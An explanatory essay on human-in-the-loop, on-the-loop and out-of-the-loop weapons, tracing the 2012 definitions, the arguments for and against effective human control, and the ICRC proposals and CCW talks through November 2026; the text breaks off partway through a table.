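# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons: control, speed and accountability

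## The three categories as defined in 2012

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons are three kinds of robotic weapon that differ in what a person does when the weapon attacks. A human-in-the-loop weapon attacks only when a person commands it to. A human-on-the-loop weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon chooses and attacks targets with no person taking part. Soldiers, lawyers, diplomats and campaigners use these terms when they argue about how far people may hand the decision to attack to a machine. Many states and campaigners want a treaty that requires effective human control. Some military writers reply that certain weapons have to act faster than people can. US policy calls for human judgment over the use of force but does not specify the person's place in the loop.

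The usual definitions come from *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published on 19 November 2012, two days before the US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons. The main author, Bonnie Docherty, was arguing for a treaty to ban weapons that attack without human control, and needed terms for what the ban would cover. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) uses the definitions as ordinary academic vocabulary, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a law article on the US military's use of artificial intelligence, still repeats them word for word.

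### The wording

The 2012 text defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself, but a person oversees it and "can override the robots' actions". A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can choose and attack targets "without any human input or interaction". Human Rights Watch used "robot" to mean any machine that can sense and act according to its program, so the categories range from remotely piloted drones to weapons with no operator.

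Selecting a target means choosing one thing to attack from everything the sensors detect, so detection alone is not selection. South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry gun for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. The gun can detect people by heat and movement from two miles away in daylight, but a soldier has to decide whether it fires, so it counts as a human-in-the-loop weapon. Delivering force means firing, releasing a bomb, or flying into the target.

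A person must give a command before the attack can happen. The definition leaves open how much a single command may cover, whether one vehicle or every vehicle of a certain type in a valley. An override stops or changes an attack that the weapon has already chosen or begun. The operator "can override" the attack only if they know about it, understand it well enough to object, and reach a working control in time.

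*Losing Humanity* treats the person's role as important because the law places duties on attackers. International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

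Human Rights Watch argued that both rules call for human judgment. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield who reviewed the 2012 text for technical accuracy, had given an example that summer in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012). He wrote that the Israeli Harpy searches for radar signals, checks each one against a database of friendly radars, and dives on any radar that is not in it. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or sits on the roof of a school. Sharkey also separated an easy proportionality problem, choosing the munition that does the least damage around a target, from a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. Software already helped with the first, but he thought the second needed a commander who could weigh the options and answer for the choice.

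### Where the terms came from

Human Rights Watch presented the categories as existing usage, writing that people "often" divided robotic weapons this way. In a follow-up paper the next April, Human Rights Watch (2013) again said it shared the usage with "many other sources", and gave the armed drones of the day as its example of a weapon in the loop.

One earlier source was the US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, which Human Rights Watch quoted. The planners predicted that people would "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring machines as they carried out certain decisions. The loop was a military model of combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected computers to cut this cycle to millionths of a second or less by 2047, too fast for a person to take part. They also wanted the people monitoring a machine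 to be able to override it or lower its autonomy at any moment. They left political and military leaders to resolve the legal and ethical questions before authorising machines to make lethal decisions. Docherty took the middle category from these planners, who regarded it as a goal, and quoted their forecast as a warning.

The underlying idea is older still and did not originate with weapons. In the 1970s, engineers wanted robots to work on the seabed, where divers risked their lives and remote operators had to cope with murky pictures and delayed signals. Fully independent robots were not yet technically possible, so the compromise was supervisory control. Under this arrangement, a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it remotely and occasionally steps in to steer or reprogram it. With one prototype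 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record the steps for removing a nut from a bolt, start the mechanical arm, and take over again by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button.

A drawing of this arrangement by the engineer Thomas Sheridan may be one of the earliest to show a loop, according to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). In the drawing, information runs from the sensors to a controller, instructions run back to the moving parts, and a longer circuit includes the human. Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" for most of today's decision software, partly because such software has no return path of this kind, and partly because the phrase confuses being kept informed by colleagues, which normally involves no action, with giving instructions in a control loop. The first objection is weaker for a gun, which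 does have sensors and moving parts. The second applies directly to weapons, since an operator on the loop receives information all the time but exercises control only by exception.

Sheridan also supplied the scale on which later writers have placed the three categories. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the 2000 version of this list by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and compares it with the five levels that Sharkey adapted from the same line of research in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). The match between the columns is approximate.

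| Level | What the computer does | Sharkey's level for weapons | Nearest 2012 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | 1. A person deliberates before starting any attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | 2. The program lists targets and a person chooses | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | 2 | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | 3. The program selects a target and a person must approve | In the loop |
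| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | 3 | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | 4. The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | 5. The program selects and attacks without a person | Between on and out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | 5 | Out of the loop |
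| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | 5 | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | 5 | Out of the loop |

Half of the scale falls within the human-in-the-loop category. A pilot who finds a target unaided and an operator who presses "approve" on a target selected by software are both in the loop, though the pilot decides much more. Level 7 is hard to place because the person learns of an attack too late to stop it but can still stop the next one.

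The division between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, and is easy to miss. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a paper on teamwork between people and machines, describes the two levels as a single band in which the machine recommends and executes actions under human oversight. That grouping may be adequate for a collision warning in a car, but for a weapon it puts attacks that require human permission in the same class as attacks that don't.

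The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a more basic criticism in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that because the ten-level scale has a single dimension, every step towards automation has to be a step away from human control. He would rate the two separately and aim for a high level of both. The three loop categories share the scale's assumption. A naval gun that aims and fires by itself, but only within limits an officer has set on sector, height, speed and hours, is both highly automated and under a good deal of control, and the term "on the loop" describes only part of that.

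### The wider meaning of "fully autonomous weapon"

Human Rights Watch proposed a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and from the start it used this term for more than the third category. The term covered every out-of-the-loop weapon and also any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was so limited that the person was, in effect, out of the loop.

They gave two examples. In one, a computer decides to fire and the operator does not have enough time to override it. In the other, one operator has to oversee a swarm of dozens of unmanned aircraft. In tests in August 2012, one person on the ground had commanded a swarm with a laptop and a military radio. The aircraft were unarmed, and the designers meant to keep a human on the loop, but many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of machines.

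Human Rights Watch cited Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured what he called lethal autonomous robots but wanted them to have some form of human override. He thought the oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

The wider definition guards against a state calling a weapon supervised because it has a stop button that nobody could use in time. But it also means that whether a weapon is fully autonomous no longer depends on the weapon alone. An operator watching two aircraft is on the loop, but if the same operator has to watch fifty, they may become fully autonomous weapons without any change to the aircraft. The 2012 report does not specify how many aircraft would be too many or how few seconds would be too few. It leaves the limit of acceptable autonomy to further study, so the proposed ban had no boundary where states were most likely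 to disagree about one. The US directive avoids this difficulty by counting a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, whether or not it is supervised.

Both examples of the test concern an override that fails. Neither concerns a command that a person gives without thinking, although Thurnher's remark was about an operator who approves an engagement. If weak supervision can move a weapon out of the human-on-the-loop category, it seems that approval given without thinking should also move one out of the human-in-the-loop category.

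### Automatic and autonomous machines

In 2012 Human Rights Watch stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although navies had been using guns that fire by themselves for more than thirty years. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx on a ship in 1980. This radar-guided gun shoots at incoming missiles and threatening aircraft. The Navy says it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages autonomously, and then assesses whether it has made a kill. Taken literally, this describes a weapon that comes close to selecting targets and delivering force without human input.

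Human Rights Watch borrowed Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. In Sharkey's terms, an automatic robot goes through a fixed series of programmed steps in structured surroundings, as a factory arm does when it paints cars. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open and unstructured surroundings and uses its sensors to adjust what it does. The two differ in how much their surroundings can vary, and therefore in how well a programmer can foresee what the machine will meet. On this basis, Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx, its land-based version, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis as "automatic weapons defense systems". It regarded them as a step towards autonomy that deserved further study, but not as the main subject of its report.

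*Losing Humanity* added that these systems seemed less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary, defensive, and built to destroy munitions. That description reasonably fits a gun that guards a base against mortar shells, but it fits the Phalanx less well. The Phalanx sits on a moving ship. Its targets have always included aircraft, and newer models also engage helicopters and small gunboats, all of which may have people in them. The sea around a warship is simpler than a street, but airliners and fishing boats cross it, so it is a far less controlled setting than a paint shop.

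The Harpy is harder to classify because it is neither stationary nor defensive. It flies to a patrol area and searches for a radar to destroy, and no person selects the particular radar after launch. Human Rights Watch still listed it among the precursors, reasoning that humans controlled the decision to use lethal force. That is true only if launching the weapon counts as making that decision. The distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons thus adds a second test, based on surroundings and targets, to the first test, based on the person's role, and the two can give different results for the same weapon.

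### A ship's gun in three modes

A crew could in principle run a Phalanx-type gun in any of the three ways, so it is a useful example of what changes from one category to the next. Suppose the ship's radar picks up a fast object 20 seconds before it would strike. The gun needs 12 of those seconds to track the object, aim and fire, and for the rounds to reach it. In any such engagement, a person has at most the time that remains, which here is 8 seconds. These figures are invented, and real systems often leave less time.

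With a human in the loop, the gun tracks the object and shows it to an officer, who judges whether it is a missile and must press a key for the gun to fire. If the officer does nothing, because of doubt, a faulty screen or a moment away from the console, the gun does not fire. That spares the crew of a friendly aircraft but lets a missile hit the ship. Control is strongest in this category because every attack needs a person's order, and so is accountability, because one identifiable person ordered the attack on that target. The response is slower, however, because the officer's decision time is added to the gun's 12 seconds, and decisions queue up when several missiles are in the air.

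With a human on the loop, the gun shows the officer the same object and the same countdown, but after 8 seconds it fires unless the officer overrides it. If the officer freezes, the gun destroys the object, whether it is a missile or a friendly aircraft. The ship no longer depends on a quick response, and one officer can watch several engagements at once, but the officer's control is reduced to stopping an attack. Accountability is also less clear, because the officer's part in a wrong attack is a failure to act, which may be excusable, and some of the blame moves to the commander who chose this mode and the people who wrote the program.

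An officer who needs 5 seconds to decide can approve or veto in time, but one who needs 10 seconds can do neither. With the officer in the loop, approval comes too late to save the ship; with the officer on the loop, the gun fires before the officer has decided whether to veto. If approving and vetoing take equally long, moving the officer from in the loop to on the loop changes what happens when time runs out but does not give the officer more time to decide. The crew could also let the gun fire immediately and keep the override for stopping later bursts, which is faster but removes any chance of preventing the first burst.

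With the human out of the loop, the gun fires as soon as the object meets its programmed criteria, and nothing anyone on board does in those 20 seconds changes that. The ship gets the fastest response, has time for a second burst if the first misses, and needs nobody at the console, but no one can catch the program's mistakes. People decided beforehand when to switch the gun on and what it should treat as a threat, without seeing this object. Human Rights Watch argued that neither the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer nor the machine could satisfactorily be held responsible for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon.

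*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) offers an engineering rule of thumb for choosing among the modes. It recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may be too slow and do not have to approve every decision. The ship's gun meets the first condition for a human on the loop. But whether a person must approve every decision to attack is in dispute, and engineering cannot settle it.

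The clearest difference between in-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons is what happens if the operator does nothing. Wilson and colleagues ask designers of any such system whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. For weapons, the answer matters legally. Sharkey rejects the veto arrangement partly because an attack that goes ahead unless a human intervenes undermines the presumptions by which the law protects civilians. One of these is that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under that rule, unresolved doubt should prevent an attack, but an on-the-loop weapon will attack unless the operator stops it. When an object is closing on a warship at the speed of a missile, there may be little doubt to resolve, and the crew could die if the weapon waited for an instruction. Attacking by default makes sense for the ship's gun but could be unlawful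 against a person walking towards a checkpoint.

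## The case for requiring effective human control

Supporters of a treaty believe that people should control the use of force closely enough to affect what a weapon attacks. Bonnie Docherty and her colleagues at Human Rights Watch set out the early case for this in *Losing Humanity*, mainly out of concern for civilians. They thought that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war and would also remove non-legal restraints on killing. The next year, a UN investigator raised a moral objection that would apply even to a weapon that obeyed the law perfectly.

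### Reading intentions and weighing harm

The rule of distinction is hard to apply when fighters wear no uniform. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a soldier may have to work out what someone is doing and why. Human Rights Watch wrote that telling a fearful civilian from an attacker means having to "understand the intentions behind a human's actions, something a robot could not do". It gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire, but a machine might detect only one person running towards it and two others carrying weapons.

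The law does require attackers to judge intentions in such cases, but the prediction that a robot could never do so looks less certain now than it did in 2012. Human Rights Watch considered two technical remedies, algorithms to analyse a combat situation numerically and "strong" artificial intelligence to imitate human thought, and expected both to fall short. AI models can now often describe a scene like the one with the toy guns from a photograph. A weapon would have a harder task because it would have to judge correctly within seconds, often from poor images, while an enemy tried to deceive it.

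Proportionality is difficult for another reason. Suppose a commander can destroy an enemy command post next to a house where four people live. Software can estimate how far the blast will reach and how likely each person is to die. But it can't look up how many civilian deaths destroying the post would justify, because the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage. The answer depends on the state of the battle and on what else the commander could do. Human Rights Watch quoted the US Air Force, which calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination", and the Red Cross's commentary, which appeals to the common sense and good faith of commanders.

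A programmer who entered a fixed rate in advance would be making the judgment without knowing the situation. Armed forces sometimes set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a senior officer must approve a strike, but this threshold only determines who has to judge the attack.

Both arguments are strongest where people and buildings are mixed together and circumstances change quickly. They have much less force when a gun is shooting at missiles on the open sea, where there may be no civilians to recognise or weigh. A ban based on these arguments alone would therefore have to depend on where a weapon is used and against what.

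### Compassion and public conscience

Human Rights Watch also argued that soldiers have reasons to hold back apart from the law. People are more reluctant to harm someone they identify with, and a robot cannot feel this reluctance. The organization thought losing this restraint would matter most under a dictator. A dictator who orders troops to fire on their own people has to fear that they will refuse or change sides, but would not have to fear this from robots.

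They also worried that political leaders might go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers could die, and that civilians caught in the fighting would then suffer more of the harm. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that human control is what matters, because it applies to any technology that keeps soldiers out of danger, including a drone whose pilot makes every decision from another continent.

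Human Rights Watch's last legal argument in 2012 concerned the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch read this as a prohibition on weapons that offend public conscience, and expected fully autonomous weapons to do so.

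Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides how other rules are read. It is also hard to establish what the public conscience dictates. In a 2016 survey, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans opposed autonomous weapons less when told that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them. The clause gives campaigners a good reason to ask states for a new rule, but it is a weak basis for claiming that one already exists.

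### Respect for the person killed

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN Human Rights Council's independent investigator of unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he suggested that it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war and would, on average, save lives. Unlike the arguments so far, this objection does not depend on what machines can do or on what the public thinks.

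Heyns argued that because a machine has no morality and cannot die, it should not have "the power of life and death over human beings". Handing over the decision to kill also removes the moment in which a person might reflect and hold back. Drones had already put physical distance between attackers and the people they killed, and Heyns wrote that autonomous weapons would also detach people from the decision to kill.

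Heyns acknowledged the opposing view that these weapons could make war more humane, so that rejecting them altogether might amount to a failure to protect life. He asked each state to adopt a moratorium on developing and using the weapons until states had agreed on a framework for them, but did not call for an immediate permanent ban. Part of his case was about timing. Armed forces first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and ruled out attacks, but they dropped this restriction once the military advantage became clear. Governments know little about a technology's risks before it exists, but once it does, the people who have invested in it may resist control.

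The philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the moral objection in "Robots and Respect" (2016). He drew on Thomas Nagel's account of the ethics of war, in which hostility towards a person must respond to something about that person, such as the threat they pose. This is why a soldier may shoot at an enemy fighter but not at a bystander. On this view, even enemies stand in a minimal relationship to each other as human beings. If a robot does the killing, no human stands in that relationship to the victim, so the attack fails to respect the victim's humanity.

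Sparrow saw that this version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. A commander can reply that the robot is a tool, like a cruise missile, and that the commander is the one who kills. Sparrow thought the charge of disrespect would then depend on what people conventionally take this way of killing to express. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, similarly, does the dead person no physical harm, but almost everyone understands it as contempt. Conventions can change, so this is a weaker foundation than many critics of autonomous weapons have claimed. Sparrow still considered it sufficient to justify a ban, although he thought the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than its critics allowed.

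The commander's reply is more convincing when the commander knows who the weapon will attack. A commander who sends a missile at a particular enemy position has responded to something about the people in it, while one who sends a weapon into a valley to attack anyone who matches a description has not considered any of them individually. The argument from respect is therefore strongest against weapons that search for human targets, and does not apply to a gun that destroys incoming shells.

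### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that robots have no emotions. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, he argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Army's medical service. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

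Arkin gave several reasons why a robot might do better. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, even if the delay means its own destruction. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin thought a machine could avoid this. He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against legal constraints and blocks any attack that breaks one. In one simulated test, a drone found a gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because the rules of engagement protected the site.

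However, a drone needs only a map to recognise a cemetery. It does not have to read anyone's intentions, the task at which Human Rights Watch expected machines to fail. Arkin's claim was also conditional and concerned future machines. He supported a moratorium until robots could meet the standard, which put him closer to Heyns than to people who wanted to deploy such weapons soon.

Human Rights Watch replied that emotions do not always lead to irrational killing, and that empathy often prevents it. Both sides are probably right about the emotions they emphasise, and an army that removes fear and anger from the battlefield also removes compassion. The evidence on whether civilians would be safer overall is lopsided, because investigators can count the people whom soldiers killed in rage or panic, but hardly anyone records the shots that soldiers decided not to fire.

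Two further replies seem stronger to me than the appeal to empathy, though neither rules out a lawful autonomous weapon. 

A government that plans a massacre can leave out the ethical governor, the software that blocks unlawful shots, or rewrite its constraints, but it can't prevent every soldier from refusing an order. An army could also install the governor on a weapon that a soldier fires, so that the software blocks unlawful shots and the soldier can still decline lawful ones. Arkin's evidence about soldiers' misconduct therefore doesn't show that humans should be taken out of the loop.

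### What the 2012 proposal would ban

Human Rights Watch asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both in a binding treaty and in national law. It also asked them to review any technology that could lead to such weapons, starting at the earliest stage of development, and asked roboticists to adopt a code of conduct.

The ban would leave states free to use remotely piloted drones, sentry guns that need a soldier's command, and weapons with a supervisor who can really intervene. Human Rights Watch also did not seek to ban automatic defences against missiles, rockets and shells, although it had doubts about them. It quoted the military analyst Peter Singer, who wrote that the operator of the land-based Phalanx has half a second to override it. It also noted that shrapnel from a successful interception can hurt civilians below.

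Human Rights Watch exempted, as an automatic defence, a gun that protects bases against mortar shells. Its operator has half a second to veto its fire, which is hardly effective supervision. The proposed ban therefore covers only some human-on-the-loop weapons. It would apply to a poorly supervised drone swarm but not to the gun, even if the gun's operator has less time to react.

### From the loop to "meaningful human control"

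Campaigners soon wanted a term that described the quality of a person's control and not only their position in the loop. In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons regulation, replied in a paper the next month that the promise meant little until the government explained what such control involved. It proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

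Article 36 reasoned that almost everyone would reject a weapon that applied force with no human control, and that most people would also reject having someone press a button whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding what will happen. The second arrangement meets the definition of a human-in-the-loop weapon, so a law that only required a human in the loop would permit it.

In a memorandum for diplomats that November, Article 36 set out three requirements for control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular target, and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements are stricter than the 2012 definitions in one way, because they cover what the person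 knows. The memorandum does not specify how large an "individual attack" may be or how much information is adequate.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what "meaningful" meant. That made it more useful for starting talks than for writing a rule that a commander could follow.

### The Red Cross proposal of 2021

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, made a more specific proposal in May 2021. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once a person activates it, the weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the attack will happen.

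The ICRC recommended two bans. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons that people design or use to attack human beings. For all remaining autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
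- on the area, duration and scale of use, so that a person can judge a specific attack
- on the situation, for example by using the weapon only where no civilians are present
- on the working arrangement between person and machine, so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time

The table compares this proposal with the one from 2012. Neither organisation classified every weapon listed, so some entries are inferences from the proposals' wording.

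| Weapon | 2012 category | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | ICRC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | In the loop | Allow | Outside the proposal |
| Sentry gun that fires at people only on a soldier's command | In the loop | Allow | Outside the proposal |
| Sentry gun that fires at people unless a soldier overrides it | On the loop | Ban if the override is ineffective | Ban |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles unless an officer overrides it | On the loop | Study further | Allow within limits |
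| Drone swarm that attacks tanks under one overworked supervisor | On the loop in name only | Ban | Allow only within limits, such as effective supervision |
| Weapon that searches for military radars by itself | Out of the loop | Unclear; treats the Harpy as a precursor | Allow within limits if its effects are predictable |

The two organisations differ most over the sentry gun with a working override. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, it would not be fully autonomous, but the ICRC would ban it because it targets people. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people fits the argument from respect, and its proposed limits on time, place and target would leave fewer hard judgments about distinction and proportionality after activation.

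At the UN talks in 2026, the ICRC's delegate said that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's position does not require a person to steer or watch the weapon throughout an attack. On this view, an officer who confines a weapon to one type of target, in a small area and for a short time, may have more control than a supervisor who watches a screen but cannot react in time.

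### The experts' text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

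The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that the word "capable" makes this description very broad. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, almost any component might contribute to an attack, and states might have to treat it as part of a weapon.

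Just before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the group understood the paragraph to concern what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also said that if the people planning an attack pick out a particular group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation, they have selected those targets. If they name only a class of targets and the system finds the members of that class, the description can still cover the system. The 2012 definitions had left open how much one human command could cover, and this reading at least partly answers that question.

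The provisions on human control were harder to agree on. A draft by the expert group (CCW GGE, 2025) had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final session the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the new word order because the old phrase might suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, plan the mission, set its limits and activate it. The United Kingdom likewise thought that direct human mechanisms were only one part of control, and that human judgment was the essential requirement.

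Other states wanted to keep the person closer to the attack. Panama called human control central to the discussion and said it was needed to establish who is responsible when an attack by an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Bangladesh worried that wording about "direct or indirect" control could reduce the human role to a remote or procedural one. But Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and no one could intervene meaningfully.

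Delegations also disagreed about the measures that would put control into practice, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. The ICRC and Egypt regarded them as a required minimum, while Canada thought states should choose among them according to the circumstances. The ICRC asked the group to restore an earlier restriction that allowed only targets that are military by nature, because a building or vehicle that is military only through its current use may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

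Some provisions were dropped to make consensus possible. The 2025 draft would have told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the last week, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to another United Nations transcript, and Switzerland described the remaining text as the minimum needed to move forward.

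Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its interpretation that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. It also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for understating the progress that states had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The experts agreed that people must have a role, but did not agree that a person must be able to stop an attack once it has begun.

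### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Political pressure had grown by then. In August, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

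A group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the CCW) by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft due in 2028.

About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though the legal news service Jurist describes these as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a looser test.

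The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The US preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its objection to the rules of procedure also forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. In March, the US and Russia had argued that existing law was enough, according to ThePrint. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

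The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the group to settle which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The mandate kept Schialer's two-year period but dropped his commitment to a protocol. The group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will decide only after the drafting is finished.

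Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the urgency the technology required.

The states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want supporters of a treaty to prepare a separate process outside the CCW, The News International reported. States took this route to adopt strong treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined either one. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could clearly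 require human control, but it might not bind the countries best able to build the weapons.

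## The case for weapons that act faster than people can

Many military writers would like people to control every attack, but argue that people sometimes can't. A missile may arrive before anyone has worked out what it is, or eight missiles may arrive together. An enemy may jam the radio link to a drone, and an army may have more drones than people to fly them. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, argues that an operator in the loop slows the response even when only accepting the machine's recommendation, and that an operator on the loop will often intervene too late.

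### The time left for a decision

A defender can estimate this time from a few distances and speeds. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, and the ship has to destroy it at a distance of 5 km. The missile must cover the 15 km in between. As in the earlier example of the ship's gun, a person can use only the time that tracking and the interceptor's flight leave over:

Decision window = (detection distance − intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time − tracking time

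An interceptor that averages 900 metres per second (m/s) takes about 5.6 seconds to fly 5 km, and tracking might take another 10 seconds. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 15 km in 50 seconds, which leaves about 34 seconds for a decision. A missile at 900 m/s covers it in less than 17 seconds, which leaves about 1 second. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the officer's decision time to about a thirtieth, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 15.6 seconds in both cases.

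Attacking with more missiles also leaves less time to judge each one. If eight of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer has to judge them in turn, the officer has about 4 seconds for each instead of 34. The table applies the same assumptions to other speeds. All the figures are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

| Speed of the incoming weapon | Time to decide about one | Time for each of eight arriving together |
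|---|---|---|
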